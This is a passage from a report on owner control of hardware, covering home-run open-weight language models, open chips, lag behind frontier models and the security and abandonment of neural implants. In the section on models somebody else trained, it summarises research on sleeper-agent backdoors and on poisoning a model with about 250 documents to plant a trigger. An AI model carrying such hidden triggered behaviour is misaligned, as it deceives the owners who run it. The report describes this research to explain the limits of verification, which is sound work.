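Owners can also compress a model further. Bonsai 2 27B is a version of Qwen3.8 27B in which each parameter takes one of three values, and its file is 7.2 GB. *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field* (Bartlett, 2026) reports that Bonsai ran 1.8 times as fast as the four-bit version but got 12 of 47 cases right in a small test of routing requests, while the four-bit version got 19. Bonsai fits on a 12 GB card such as the RTX 3060, which sold second-hand for a median of $300.

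| Hardware | Price | Model | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used RTX 3060, 12 GB | $300 | Bonsai 2 27B | At most 50 |
| RTX 5090, 32 GB | Under $2,500 in August 2025 | Qwen3.8 27B at four bits | At most 106 |
| Corsair desktop computer | $3,999.99 | Qwen3.8 27B | 19.8, measured |
| Computer with 384 GB of memory | $3,600 for the memory | GLM-5.2 at four bits | At most 4.5 |

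The "at most" figures are ceilings calculated from bandwidth, without multi-token prediction.

### One billion parameters at 180 nm

All the processors in that table are closed. Someone who wants to run a language model on a chip made with an open process design kit has far less memory to work with. In GlobalFoundries' open 180 nm kit, the largest ready-made memory block stores 512 bytes and measures about 432 by 485 µm, or 0.209 mm². A 20 mm² chip from a shared run has about 13 mm² inside its ring of contact pads, enough for 62 blocks, or 31,744 bytes. A model with a billion parameters takes 500 MB at four bits, so it would need

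500,000,000 ÷ 31,744 ≈ 15,750 chips

One 180 nm chip filled with the published memory blocks could hold about 63,000 parameters, enough to recognise a few spoken words. A billion-parameter model would need about 16,000 of these chips, which would cost about $110,000 at $7 each and have no room left for the circuits that do the multiplying. The published blocks take about 51 µm² per bit, while a good commercial 180 nm memory cell takes about 5, but even with ten times the density, the model would fill nearly 1,600 chips. The newer 22 nm Baochip-1x has 4 MiB of permanent storage, so about 120 of them could hold the same model.

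Buying the memory makes the project feasible. Eight common 64 MB memory chips can hold the whole model, and a single open chip can do the arithmetic. If the connection is 16 bits wide and runs at 100 MHz, it carries 200 MB a second, so each token takes 2.5 seconds. Eight multipliers running at 50 MHz can do the roughly 400 million multiplications a second that this requires. The small language model would then write at about the speed of handwriting, on a processor whose whole layout is public.

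The owner would then depend on the maker of the memory, but can limit what that maker could do. The parameters of an open-weight model are public, so the open chip only has to detect changes to them, not hide them. With each block of parameters, it can store a short tag computed from the block, its address and a secret key, and stop if a tag does not match. Replacing memory with an older copy, a danger for protected servers, achieves nothing here because the parameters never change. The user's conversation is private and changes, so the chip has to encrypt it and keep track of the latest version, but the conversation is much smaller than the model.

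### How far behind the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090 graphics card could run models as good as the best in the world had been 6 to 12 months earlier. In May 2026, it found that open-weight models of any size lagged the best models by an average of four months, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Few of the larger open-weight models can run on home hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Interconnects' *kimi k3 the open weights escalation*. At four bits per parameter, it would fill the memory of 44 RTX 5090s.

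In the newest measurement, from 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier (Raschka 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag is longer for some skills. It is six to seven months in computer security (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*) and about seven months in reasoning about pictures of furniture assembly (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*).

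Whether open models' lag behind closed ones is shrinking depends on how one measures it. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that open models took eight and a half months to match the first closed reasoning model and five to six months to match the first closed model that works as an agent. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extrapolated the trend on one popular index to a lag of zero on that date. Dborin then repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks and found that the average lag was flat at just under five months. On 3 December 2026, the lag was three months by Raschka's measure.

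Models small enough to run on one graphics card have also kept improving. In April 2026, Qwen3.5 27B matched a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released eight months earlier, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026). In August, its successor, Qwen3.8 27B, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point below GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are about 28 and 63 times its size (Willison, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, 2026).

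That result came far earlier than *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) had predicted. Its forecast, which was meant to be cautious, was that a 32 GB card would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027. Osman relied on a study of 51 models which found that the number of parameters needed for a given ability halves every three and a half months. At that rate, going from 744 billion to 27 billion parameters takes 4.8 halvings, or about 17 months. Either small models are improving much faster than that, or the index overstates their ability.

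There are good reasons to doubt the index. Small models can store fewer facts. Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-5 had equal overall scores, but on a test that subtracts points for wrong answers, Artificial Analysis gave Qwen3.5 27B −42 and GPT-5 −10. Older tests can also fail to separate the best models. On a harder version of the index in September, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36 and the leading closed models scored 53, according to Artificial Analysis.

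Developers can also train for the tests. Cloutier and colleagues point out that exercises closely resembling a public benchmark are easy to create. They still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 outscored it in their own comparison. Botmonster Tech reports a similar problem with Inkling 2 Mini, which beats Qwen3.8 27B on most published coding benchmarks but ranked lower in the first independent test on real coding work, because it read the code without editing a file.

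Home users also run these models under worse conditions than the testers do, because they usually compress the model and their machines are slower. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives an average of 28.8 minutes per task on rented machines that generate 64 tokens a second. At the Corsair's 19.8 tokens a second, the average task would take about an hour and a half.

*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) found that local models equalled or beat frontier models on 71.3% of single questions in 2025, up from 23.2% in 2023. Local models are probably still six to 12 months behind frontier models on short questions and self-contained reasoning. They are likely to be further behind on obscure facts and long tasks.

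### What a lag of a few months means

A constant lag in months can mean a small or a very large difference in ability, depending on how fast the frontier moves. One common measure of ability is the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every *D* months and a user is *L* months behind, the best closed model handles tasks

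2^(*L*/*D*)

times as long. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag of open models at 4.4 months and the doubling time of closed ones at 5.5, which gives a ratio of 1.74. The last column below shows what would happen if progress sped up.

| Lag | Ratio if task length doubles every 5.5 months | Ratio if it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 4.4 months | 1.7 | 4.6 |
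| 12 months | 4.5 | 64 |

Mozilla also estimates that open models have been doubling faster than closed ones, every 3.9 months. If that continues, the lag will shrink.

For someone with a fixed need, such as translating letters or sorting medical records, the ratio hardly matters once a home model is good enough. A commenter on the forum thread *how far behind are open models* sometimes prefers a 27-billion-parameter model for programming, despite having access to a much stronger closed one, because having to supervise the weaker model closely helps the commenter keep understanding the code. The ratio matters a great deal to someone with an opponent. A person defending a computer against an attacker with a newer model is at a disadvantage, even if their own model would have been excellent last year.

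Raschka notes that the published lag also leaves out models that companies have not released. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests two ways the gap could grow. The leading companies could restrict their best models to selected customers, so that smaller developers could no longer train on those models' answers. They could also use large numbers of AIs to do their research, and so increase their lead even if their share of the world's chips stayed the same.

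The number of agents an owner can run matters outside research too. Osman estimates that eight RTX 3090s can run about 15 agents based on a 27-billion-parameter model, or roughly two per card. At two per chip, the data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents that Anthropic agreed to rent would run 600,000 agents, 40,000 times as many, and each chip is much faster than a gaming card. On jobs that split easily, such as searching a huge body of code for flaws, the data centre would be far faster even if the owner had the same model, so better models at home do not solve this problem.

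One advantage of a home machine is that its owner would not have to wait for access if computing becomes scarce. Bogaart and colleagues report estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while supply is growing three- to fourfold. Providers may respond by raising prices or limiting use.

### Open accelerators and chips with a model built in

Several groups have published designs for accelerators, chips or parts of chips that specialise in the arithmetic of neural networks. Most are meant for recognising images and sounds on small devices. Counting each multiplication and each addition as one operation, their speeds are:

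| Design | What is public | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's NVDLA (2017) | RTL | 4 trillion operations a second, with 2,048 multipliers at 1 GHz |
| Berkeley's Gemmini | A program that generates the RTL in different sizes | 0.5 trillion, with 256 multipliers at 1 GHz |
| Google's Coral NPU (2025) | RTL | 0.5 trillion, for a few milliwatts |

Open designs for running language models lack fast memory far more than they lack multipliers. A 27-billion-parameter model needs about 54 billion operations per token, so either of the smaller designs, at half a trillion operations a second, could in principle do the arithmetic for nine tokens a second. To produce tokens at that rate, it would also have to read about 160 GB a second from memory. The circuits that drive such fast connections are analogue, which makes them among the hardest parts of a chip to publish.

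Memory bandwidth can also limit an FPGA. Researchers have run a 7-billion-parameter model on AMD's KV260, a small FPGA board, at about five tokens a second. The model takes up 3.5 GB at four bits per parameter, and the board has to read all of it to generate each token. Its memory supplies about 19 GB a second, which limits it to about 5.5 tokens a second, so a better circuit could hardly go faster.

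Tenstorrent, a chip company, publishes the software for its AI cards, down to the level at which programmers control the individual cores, but keeps the chip designs closed. Its Blackhole card, launched in 2025 at $1,399, has 32 GB of memory and reads it at 512 GB a second, which limits it to at most 30 tokens a second with Qwen3.8 27B. Buyers get an alternative to Nvidia and can change almost everything that runs on the card, but they cannot check the chip against a published design.

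Taalas, a Canadian startup, avoids the memory limit by building the model into the chip. Its HC1, announced in February 2026, has the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B fixed in its circuits and generates about 17,000 tokens a second for one user. Nobody can withdraw or alter the model after the sale, which appeals to people who fear forced updates. But the owner cannot correct its faults either, and Llama 3.1 was already 19 months old when Taalas announced the chip. Taalas says it can adapt the chip to a new model in about two months by changing only two mask layers. The chip's design is closed, but the model is public, so an owner could check the chip's answers against those of a copy compressed in the same way and run on another machine.

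### A model that somebody else trained

An owner can run a model at home but cannot train one of similar quality there. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. An RTX 5090 does about 200 trillion a second at the precision commonly used for training, so it would need more than 900 years. Home users therefore rely on companies to keep publishing new models, and Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has drifted towards closed releases and Meta has retreated from its earlier enthusiasm for open ones. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it. A ban or a change of company policy would leave owners with the models they had already downloaded, which would fall further behind newer ones every month.

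Owners also cannot find out everything a model has learned. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. The usual safety training did not remove this behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that an outsider might plant a similar trigger. About 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase.

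Publishing the training data would help investigators, but 250 documents are easy to miss among hundreds of millions. Few developers publish it. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its data. It does praise a Swiss public consortium for releasing a model with its data and training code.

Owners can use a hash to confirm that their copy of a model matches everyone else's, which makes it hard to secretly give one person an altered copy. The hash does not show whether the model has hidden behaviour that all the copies share. Checking the processor does not help either, because a chip that works correctly will run the hidden behaviour along with the rest of the model.

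Owners can limit the damage a model can do by restricting what it can reach, for example by disconnecting the machine from the internet. Caktus runs agents with unrestricted permissions only in isolated virtual machines, where they have no access to client code or data. Owners can also have a second model from an unrelated developer review important work.

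## Keeping control of a neural interface

Someone who distrusts an AI model running at home can disconnect the machine, but a person with electrodes in the brain may lose speech, movement or relief from pain by switching the device off. An attacker or a careless company can interfere at several points along the signal's path, most of them outside the body.

### From the electrode to the server and back

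A neuron signals with a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond and measures roughly a tenth of a millivolt at a nearby electrode. An amplifier enlarges the pulse and a converter turns it into numbers. A faulty amplifier could send direct current out through the electrode, so even a device that only records can injure tissue. *Neural implants and human safety* (2026) is about detecting single faults in amplifiers that have no capacitor between them and the electrode to block this current.

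The raw numbers quickly exceed what a small radio can send. Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes. Taking 20,000 ten-bit samples a second from each would produce

1,024 × 20,000 × 10 ≈ 205 million bits a second

Bluetooth Low Energy, a common radio for implants, carries at most about 2 million bits a second, so the implant would have to discard about 99% of the data. It could instead send a count of how often each electrode's voltage crosses a threshold. A four-bit count per electrode every 20 milliseconds comes to only 0.2 million bits a second, but whoever sets the threshold controls what the rest of the system can detect. *Hardware-Software Co-Design for Energy-Efficient Neural Recording in Wireless Implantable BCIs* (2026) describes a headstage, the unit that reads the electrodes, whose threshold and sampling rate are adjusted by an outside server to reduce the data at its source.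 Someone who took over the server could make the device miss its user's signals, and no later software could recover them.

A decoder turns the counts into movements or words, and neither task needs a remote server. The simplest cursor decoder multiplies each count by one weight for left and right and another for up and down, then adds up the results. With 1,024 electrodes and 50 updates a second, that is about 100,000 multiplications a second, which the Baochip-1x could easily manage. Speech takes more computation. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, reported a system that let a man with ALS, a disease that causes paralysis, speak with up to 97.5% of words correct. Its last step used an open language model with 6.7 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, the model would take up about 3.4 GB and fit on an ordinary gaming card.

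Companies have reason to want a remote connection to their implants, because electrodes shift and signals drift, and decoders then need regular adjustment. In 2024, many of the electrode threads in Neuralink's first participant slipped out of place, and the company restored much of the participant's lost control by changing its software. But a company that can repair a decoder remotely can usually also copy its data or switch it off.

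A clinician sets the strength, length and rate of the stimulation pulses with a programmer, often a tablet with a special radio. Some implants also adjust the pulses automatically in response to what they record.

| Point in the chain | Who can read the signal | Who can alter it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implant | Whoever can install firmware | Whoever can install firmware | The same people, or a surgeon |
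| Radio link | Anyone nearby, if the encryption is weak or missing | Anyone who can imitate the phone or programmer | Anyone with a jammer |
| Phone or computer | The makers of the app and operating system, and any malicious software | The same | The same, or an app shop that removes the app |
| Remote server | The operator, and governments that can compel it | The operator | The operator, or a lost internet connection |
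| Stimulation settings | The clinic | Anyone with a programmer that the implant accepts | The clinic, usually the user, and anyone who controls the programmer's software |

### Neural interfaces in late 2026

Simple stimulators are far more common than devices that decode intentions. *Neural Implants* (Saver and Saver, 2026) reports more than a million cochlear implants, which turn sound into stimulation of the hearing nerve, but fewer than 200 people with a permanent brain-computer interface for controlling movement or machines. Most people who already have to worry about who controls their implant therefore use it to hear, steady a tremor or dull pain.

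More than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's trials. Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that in November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. The implant is still experimental. It sends signals by radio to an app that decodes them on a computer or phone, so users depend on the company's software even when offline.

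Paradromics, another American company, makes an implant with 421 electrodes, according to the University of Michigan's *U-M multidisciplinary team leads first in-human recording with wireless brain-computer interface*. Fromson's *University of Michigan implants first-in-human Paradromics wireless brain-computer interface* describes the operation on the first long-term participant, who is in a trial for people who have difficulty speaking. A unit in the chest relays the signals to outside equipment, and Neuroscience News' *Clinical Trial Tests Fully Implantable BCI for Advanced ALS* says researchers will follow the participant for six years. The German company CorTec has an implant that records and stimulates brain activity to help people recover from strokes. A second patient received one in February 2026, according to IVAM's *Second Human Implantation of CorTec’s Brain-Computer Interface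 Completed* (2026).

The best long-term evidence on stimulating the brain directly comes from five volunteers with spinal cord injuries, who received 168 million pulses over a combined 27 years to restore a sense of touch. According to Neurotech Reports, the researchers recorded no serious adverse events. This is reassuring about carefully controlled pulses, but it doesn't show that pulses an attacker or an inexperienced owner might choose would be safe.

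Worn devices need no surgery, but *Towards Forever Access for Implanted Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Ugur, Pothukuchi and Bhattacharjee, 2024) puts the signal quality of the best implants about a hundred times higher. Electroencephalography (EEG) headbands pick up the combined activity of many neurons through the skull and can track sleep or attention. Since 2025, Meta has sold its display glasses with a wristband that reads the electrical activity of muscles and turns small finger movements into commands. Meta said that in an earlier prototype, a processor in the band decoded the signals and sent only the commands to the glasses. This is good for privacy, but the owner still cannot inspect the processor.

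### Attacks in laboratories and harm to patients

Researchers have repeatedly broken into implants in the laboratory. In 2008, Daniel Halperin and colleagues used a software-controlled radio to read a patient's details from a heart defibrillator, change its settings and make it deliver a shock. In 2018, Eduard Marin and colleagues at KU Leuven worked out the private radio protocol of a commercial neurostimulator without opening the device. They found that an attacker could send it commands, so keeping the protocol secret had given patients little protection.

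Attacks on privacy can be subtler. In 2012, Ivan Martinovic and colleagues showed volunteers pictures of bank cards, numbers and places while a consumer EEG headset recorded their brains' responses to familiar images. The responses reduced uncertainty about private facts, such as which bank a volunteer used, by about 15–40% compared with guessing. A malicious game could use similar pictures for the same attack, but the attack gives only hints about questions the attacker has already chosen and cannot read thoughts at will.

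Nobody has publicly documented an attacker injuring a patient through a neural implant, but such an attack could go unrecognised because a malicious change in stimulation could look like a fault or like the illness getting worse. Regulators are slow to recognise even ordinary faults. According to Saver and Saver, recalled neural implants had been approved an average of fifteen years before their recalls began. Even so, the known harm to patients has come mostly from surgery, faulty devices and companies that stopped supporting their devices.

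### Second Sight and its retinal implant

Second Sight, a Californian company, made the Argus II for people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, a disease that destroys the light-sensitive cells of the eye. *Visual–tactile shape perception in Argus II Participants* describes how it worked. A camera on a pair of glasses sent pictures by wire to a processor on the user's belt. The processor turned them into instructions for a 6-by-10 grid of electrodes on the retina and sent these back to a coil on the glasses. The coil transmitted both the instructions and power to the implant by radio, so the implant could not work without the equipment outside the body.

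European regulators approved the device in 2011, and the FDA followed in 2013 through a route for rare conditions that does not require full proof of effectiveness. BioEdge's *‘Beep, beep, beep’* (2026) puts the cost at about $500,000 with surgery and rehabilitation, 80% of it covered by insurance. Users saw flashes and rough shapes. One user could make out a singer on a stage and the stripes of a pedestrian crossing, according to *Brain-computer interface commercialization*. In a trial of 30 people, participants found their way better with the device on than off. Over five years, 12 of them had 24 serious adverse events between them, and doctors could treat many of these (*An update on visual prosthesis*).

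Second Sight began phasing out the Argus II in 2019 to concentrate on Orion, an implant for the visual part of the brain. In 2020 it ran short of money, laid off most of its staff and stopped technical support. More than 350 people had the device, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*. Terry Byland, the only person with Second Sight implants in both eyes, learned secondhand that support had ended. A Dutch user whose belt processor broke in 2020 had to ask doctors and other patients for spare parts. According to Science Friday, another user, Barbara Campbell, was in a New York subway station when her implant beeped and shut down after four years. Her device seems to have failed while Second Sight was still in business, so her story, which often opens articles about the company's collapse, illustrates the risk of breakdown more than abandonment.

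*Orion Cortical Implant Finds Yet Another Home* (Koff, 2026) traces how the technology then passed from one company to another. A merger with the French firm Pixium Vision fell through in 2021, and in 2022 Second Sight merged with Nano Precision Medical to form Vivani. Vivani's main business was weight-loss implants, according to MedTech Dive, and its artificial vision subsidiary, Cortigent, at one point had seven employees. In August 2026, Vivani agreed to merge Cortigent into ClearOne, a publicly traded company that had sold its conferencing business. They plan to raise $10–15 million, but Koff thinks bringing Orion to market could take ten times as much.

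If Second Sight had published the designs and software of the belt processor and glasses in 2020, another company could have made replacements, and that would have helped people whose implants still worked. It would not have repaired a dead implant or paid a surgeon to remove one. Other cases divide in a similar way:

| Company and device | People affected | What happened | Would open designs have helped? |
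|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroVista, warning of seizures | 15 in the trial | The company ran out of money, and Rita Leggett had her implant removed against her wishes | Partly, but someone had to pay for monitoring and batteries |
| Nuvectra, spinal stimulation for pain | At least 3,000 | Bankruptcy in 2019 | Yes, for programmers, chargers and software |
| Autonomic Technologies, headaches | Over 700 | The company stopped its trials in 2019 and refused access to the software that adjusts the implant | Yes, directly |
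| St. Jude Medical, later Abbott, depression | 44 who wanted to keep the device | The company paid for batteries or removal, but not for maintenance or further surgery | Very little |

The Nuvectra figure comes from the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *What do you do when your neurological-implant company goes under?* (2022), and most of the other details come from Saver and Saver. Users of the headache implant regained access to its software only after another company bought the rights. Leggett's husband offered to buy her device, but NeuroVista refused, partly because the device contained proprietary parts. George Kouvas, a researcher quoted in the University of Basel's *Help in a technological no man's land*, says such losses can be traumatic because people come to regard an implant as part of themselves.

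Patients seldom have a strong legal claim to continued treatment after a trial. Saver and Saver discuss lawsuits by people in a drug trial who wanted to continue treatment after the company, Amgen, had ended it. The courts ruled that the consent forms were between the patients and the researchers, so Amgen had promised the patients nothing. The same reasoning would probably apply to an implant. Patients may also forget what they agreed to. In one study, about a third of participants could not remember discussing access after the trial, within days or weeks of the conversation.

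### Published designs for recorders and stimulators

EEG is the easiest place to start with open hardware, because an eight-channel recorder produces little data and stays outside the body. The Cerelog ESP-EEG has published schematics and firmware and uses the ADS1299, a 24-bit converter from Texas Instruments. At 250 samples a second, its eight channels would produce 48,000 bits a second, which any laptop can record and decode. Its designer, simontheHWguy, also sells assembled boards (*Show HN*). He strongly recommends running the board from a battery, because a fault in a recorder plugged into the wall could connect the wearer to the mains.

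Buyers of neural interfaces should also check which parts are open. *Acoustic stimulation and other emerging approaches to enhance sleep* found that most open projects in this field publish software but few publish hardware schematics, with OpenBCI among the exceptions. *OpenEarable ExG* (2024) describes an ear-worn recorder whose makers published everything from circuit files to assembly instructions. All these designs have open circuit boards but still depend on closed chips.

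Researchers have also built recorders for use inside the body. *Neurochip3* describes a device that records from and stimulates animals' brains, with its schematics and firmware online. *Implications for a Wireless, External Device System to Study Electrocorticography* describes an implant, made entirely of parts anyone can buy, that records from 128 points on the surface of the brain. *An Open-Architecture Dual-Core STM32-Based Neural Interface with Low-Latency On-Device AI* (2026) runs the AI on an ordinary microcontroller in the device, so it doesn't have to wait for an outside computer. Scientists can build on these designs, but patients cannot get the devices implanted at a hospital.

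Two projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health have come much closer to patients. One, the Center for Autonomic Nerve Recording and Stimulation Systems (CARSS), received $11.7 million over three years, according to USC Viterbi. Its OpenNerve stimulator is for nerves outside the brain, such as the vagus nerve, which runs from the neck to most internal organs. CARSS expects the stimulator to cost about $8,000 and each clinical-grade lead $500–1,000, so a full set with four leads would cost $10,000–12,000 before surgery. Researchers can buy the bare circuit board for about $2,600.

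The other project, COSMIIC, started from a closed system that researchers in Cleveland had developed over nearly two decades to restore movement after spinal cord injuries. Drmay (2025), in *Healthware Highlight*, explains that Case Western Reserve University held patents on the system and did not want the liability of an open design, so the team founded a company that could license the patents and pass the rights on to users of the open files. OSHWA certified the resulting system as open hardware on 1 September 2026 (*COSMIIC System*, 2026).

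| Design | Channels | Price | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBCI Cyton, EEG | 8 | Roughly $1,000 | For research, not treatment |
| Cerelog ESP-EEG | 8 | Assembled boards on sale | A hobby and research board |
| OpenNerve | 8 for stimulation and up to 8 for sensing | About $8,000, plus leads | For research, with early human studies as the goal |
| COSMIIC | Modules with 8 channels for stimulation or 2 for muscle signals; a 64-channel module is in development | Not listed | Used in people under FDA exemptions for research |

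Both projects publish test reports and regulatory documents as well as circuits, and these documents may be the most valuable files. A team led by Nathan Makowski used COSMIIC's to get FDA permission for a new study of walking. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* adds that shared standards could protect patients from abandonment, but that investors may avoid open designs and the FDA may resist approving a general-purpose platform.

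An open design does not guarantee that patients will receive an open device, because the licences let companies build closed products from the files. Alex Baldwin of CARSS told Drmay (2025), in *Healthware Highlights*, that the team would be "very happy with that" because it would help treat more people. Public funding is also uncertain, since the programme that paid for both projects ended in 2025, although some work continues (Patel, Pikov and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the development of bioelectronic medicine*).

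### Why home-made chips stop at the skull

Brain tissue can tolerate warming of only about one degree Celsius. *Regulating Next-Generation Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Sirbu, Morley and colleagues, 2025) translates this into a power limit for an implant of some tens of milliwatts, depending on the part of the brain. HALO, a research chip from Yale, uses at most 15 milliwatts to process 46 million bits a second, about the output of 96 electrodes sampled 30,000 times a second at 16 bits per sample.

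An older manufacturing process makes this much harder. CrossBar's figures imply that each gate uses 300 times as much energy at 250 nm as at 22 nm, so a circuit that used 10 milliwatts at 22 nm would need about 3 watts at 250 nm, far above the limit. OpenNerve's two batteries hold about 1.5 watt-hours, assuming a typical 3.7 volts, and would run the 22 nm circuit for six days and the 250 nm circuit for half an hour. A garage process with transistors 10 µm long would need far more power still.

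Simple stimulators need much less computation, so heat is less of an obstacle for them than the body's moisture and salt. *Neuromodulation in 2035* says a typical implant must survive more than a decade in a warm, corrosive environment. COSMIIC's stimulator has a titanium case, according to Adom's *COSMIIC Pulse Generator Eval Board*. Fluid could get in wherever a wire leaves such a case. CARSS has its implants made in a certified factory, and SPARC's *Accelerating bioelectronic medicine with open source medical devices* lists contract manufacturers with clinical trial experience among the partnership's members. Anyone may copy the published files, but an individual would struggle to match those manufacturing conditions.

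A hobbyist can throw away fourteen bad chips and keep the fifteenth, but a chip that fails after implantation may require another operation. Ugur and colleagues put the cost of maintenance, such as replacing a battery or treating an infection, at $10,000–100,000 each time. Any inspection of the chip has to happen before the factory seals the case.

Medical approval is the last obstacle. American regulators put most such implants in their highest risk class, and Ugur and colleagues explain that companies usually seek approval for one device, with one algorithm, for one disease. Replacing the processor with a home-made one would create a different, untested device. Even interchangeable parts would leave the implant less power for its main job, because they require extra memory and more flexible circuits.

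A more realistic plan puts the owner's chip outside the body. The implant would only amplify and encrypt neural signals and deliver stimulation within fixed limits, and the owner's own device would hold the keys, decode the signals and decide what to send on. The owner would still have to trust the implant, but could replace everything else without surgery.

### Should owners be able to change the firmware?

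Supporters of owner control point out that the device is inside the owner's body. They can argue that a patient consents to what an implant does at the time of surgery, and that a later update can change what it does. The headache patients could have recalibrated their stimulators if they, or a technician they chose, had been allowed to use the software. If wearers held the keys, a government would also have to coerce them one at a time.

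The closest practical evidence comes from diabetes treatment. Patients wrote software that links a glucose sensor to an insulin pump, at first by exploiting a security flaw in old pumps. In a 2022 trial with 97 participants, Mercedes Burnside and colleagues found that by the end, people using an open-source system of this kind had healthy glucose levels 71% of the time, compared with 55% in the control group. No one in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar. But in 2019 the FDA warned of a patient who needed medical help after an unauthorised combination of devices gave too much insulin.

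Opponents can reply that a pump user can measure glucose and pull out the needle. A person with a brain stimulator may be unable to measure its effect or disconnect it, and the stimulation may alter the mood or judgement they use to assess the result. A failed update can also disable an implant. When 465,000 American pacemakers needed a security update in 2017, the maker's earlier experience suggested that about 0.003% of them, or about 14, would stop working altogether, even though clinics were installing tested software. Sirbu and colleagues insist that an implant must recover from a failed update without surgery.

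The evidence from diabetes is encouraging for motivated patients supported by a community of skilled programmers, but much less so for a few hundred people with a rare brain implant. The risks also vary widely with the kind of firmware change. A bad cursor decoder is annoying, but the user can reload the old one, whereas a bad stimulation program can cause a seizure. Owners should be free to replace decoders that run outside the body, while changes to stimulation could require the agreement of both the patient and a clinician.

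Fixed circuits can make owner control safer. OpenNerve delivers up to 5 milliamps through a resistance of 1,600 ohms, which takes 8 volts. If a stimulator with those limits had a 1-microfarad capacitor in series with the electrode, a constant current would charge it fully in

*t* = *CV* ÷ *I* = 0.000001 × 8 ÷ 0.005 = 1.6 milliseconds

The current would then stop regardless of the firmware's commands. This protects tissue from a continuous current, but not from short pulses at a harmful rate or in the wrong place. A separate circuit could limit the pulse rate, but no circuit can determine whether a permitted pattern is good for a particular patient.

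The maker's signing key is also a risk. Saver and Saver point out that patents, copyright and licences can keep patients from altering their devices. Since 2021, American copyright rules have allowed people to bypass digital locks to repair medical devices, but only to restore the original function, and the rules do not oblige a maker to hand over its signing key. A sensible compromise is for the maker to deposit the key and source code with an independent body, which would release them to a qualified successor if the maker closed or ended support. An implant meant to work into the 2040s should also be able to check post-quantum signatures from the start.

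### Neural data laws

Chile added protection for brain activity to its constitution in 2021. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the change, then bought a headset from the American company Emotiv and sued over the storage of his brain data. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete the data and told health and customs authorities to examine the device. The ruling was the first of its kind and still stands, but it binds only the parties to the case and did not establish a right to decode signals locally or to change a device.

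American health privacy law applies mainly to hospitals, insurers and their contractors, so it may not cover data that an implant sends straight to its maker. Several states have tried to close this gap, and laws are in force in Colorado, California, Montana and, since July 2026, Connecticut, but they differ in what they cover. Colorado's covers neural data only if a company uses or intends to use it to identify someone. California's includes signals from nerves throughout the body, while Connecticut's is limited to the brain and spinal cord, so it may not apply to a wristband that reads muscles. Saver and Saver note that most states have no such law.

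UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. Under its terms, governments should treat neural data as sensitive and guard against its misuse at work and with children. The recommendation is not binding, so patients cannot rely on it in court, but legislators can use it as a model.

None of these measures requires a company to keep an implant working. Saver and Saver propose that makers set money aside before a trial to support participants afterwards, and that regulators encourage interchangeable parts. They also warn that special rules for neural implants could discourage companies from developing them. A modest fund seems worth that risk, because abandonment is the harm patients have most clearly suffered.

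### Questions to ask before accepting a device

1. Can decoding run locally? The maker should be able to demonstrate the device working for several days without an internet connection or an account, and list everything it sends when it is online. If the decoder needs occasional adjustment, the user or a local clinic should be able to do it.

2. Who signs updates? The user should know who holds the keys, whether they can refuse or reverse an update, and how they will learn of an urgent security fix. The implant should keep a working copy of its old firmware in case the new one fails.

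3. Can stimulation be limited in hardware? A good answer gives the maximum current, charge and pulse rate that the circuit allows even if its software is malicious. There should also be a way to switch stimulation off without the phone, and a doctor should explain whether stopping suddenly is dangerous.

4. What happens if the maker closes? The patient should ask for a signed commitment from the company itself, since a hospital's consent form may not bind it. The commitment should cover spare parts, batteries, programming equipment and removal, and say who will pay. It should also say where the company has deposited the source code and keys. For an established product, the maker should have failure records too. Advanced Bionics' *Reliability Report* (2026), for example, tracks 49,440 cochlear implants of a single model and shows what share of them are still working after each year.

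## Chips that enforce rules on their owners

A circuit that caps the current from a brain stimulator also prevents the device's owner from exceeding the cap. AI chips could carry similar limits. They would need much the same parts as Project Sovereign aims to give its users: a public design, a key derived from the silicon and a sensor that detects tampering. But they would also have to resist tampering by the people who bought them.

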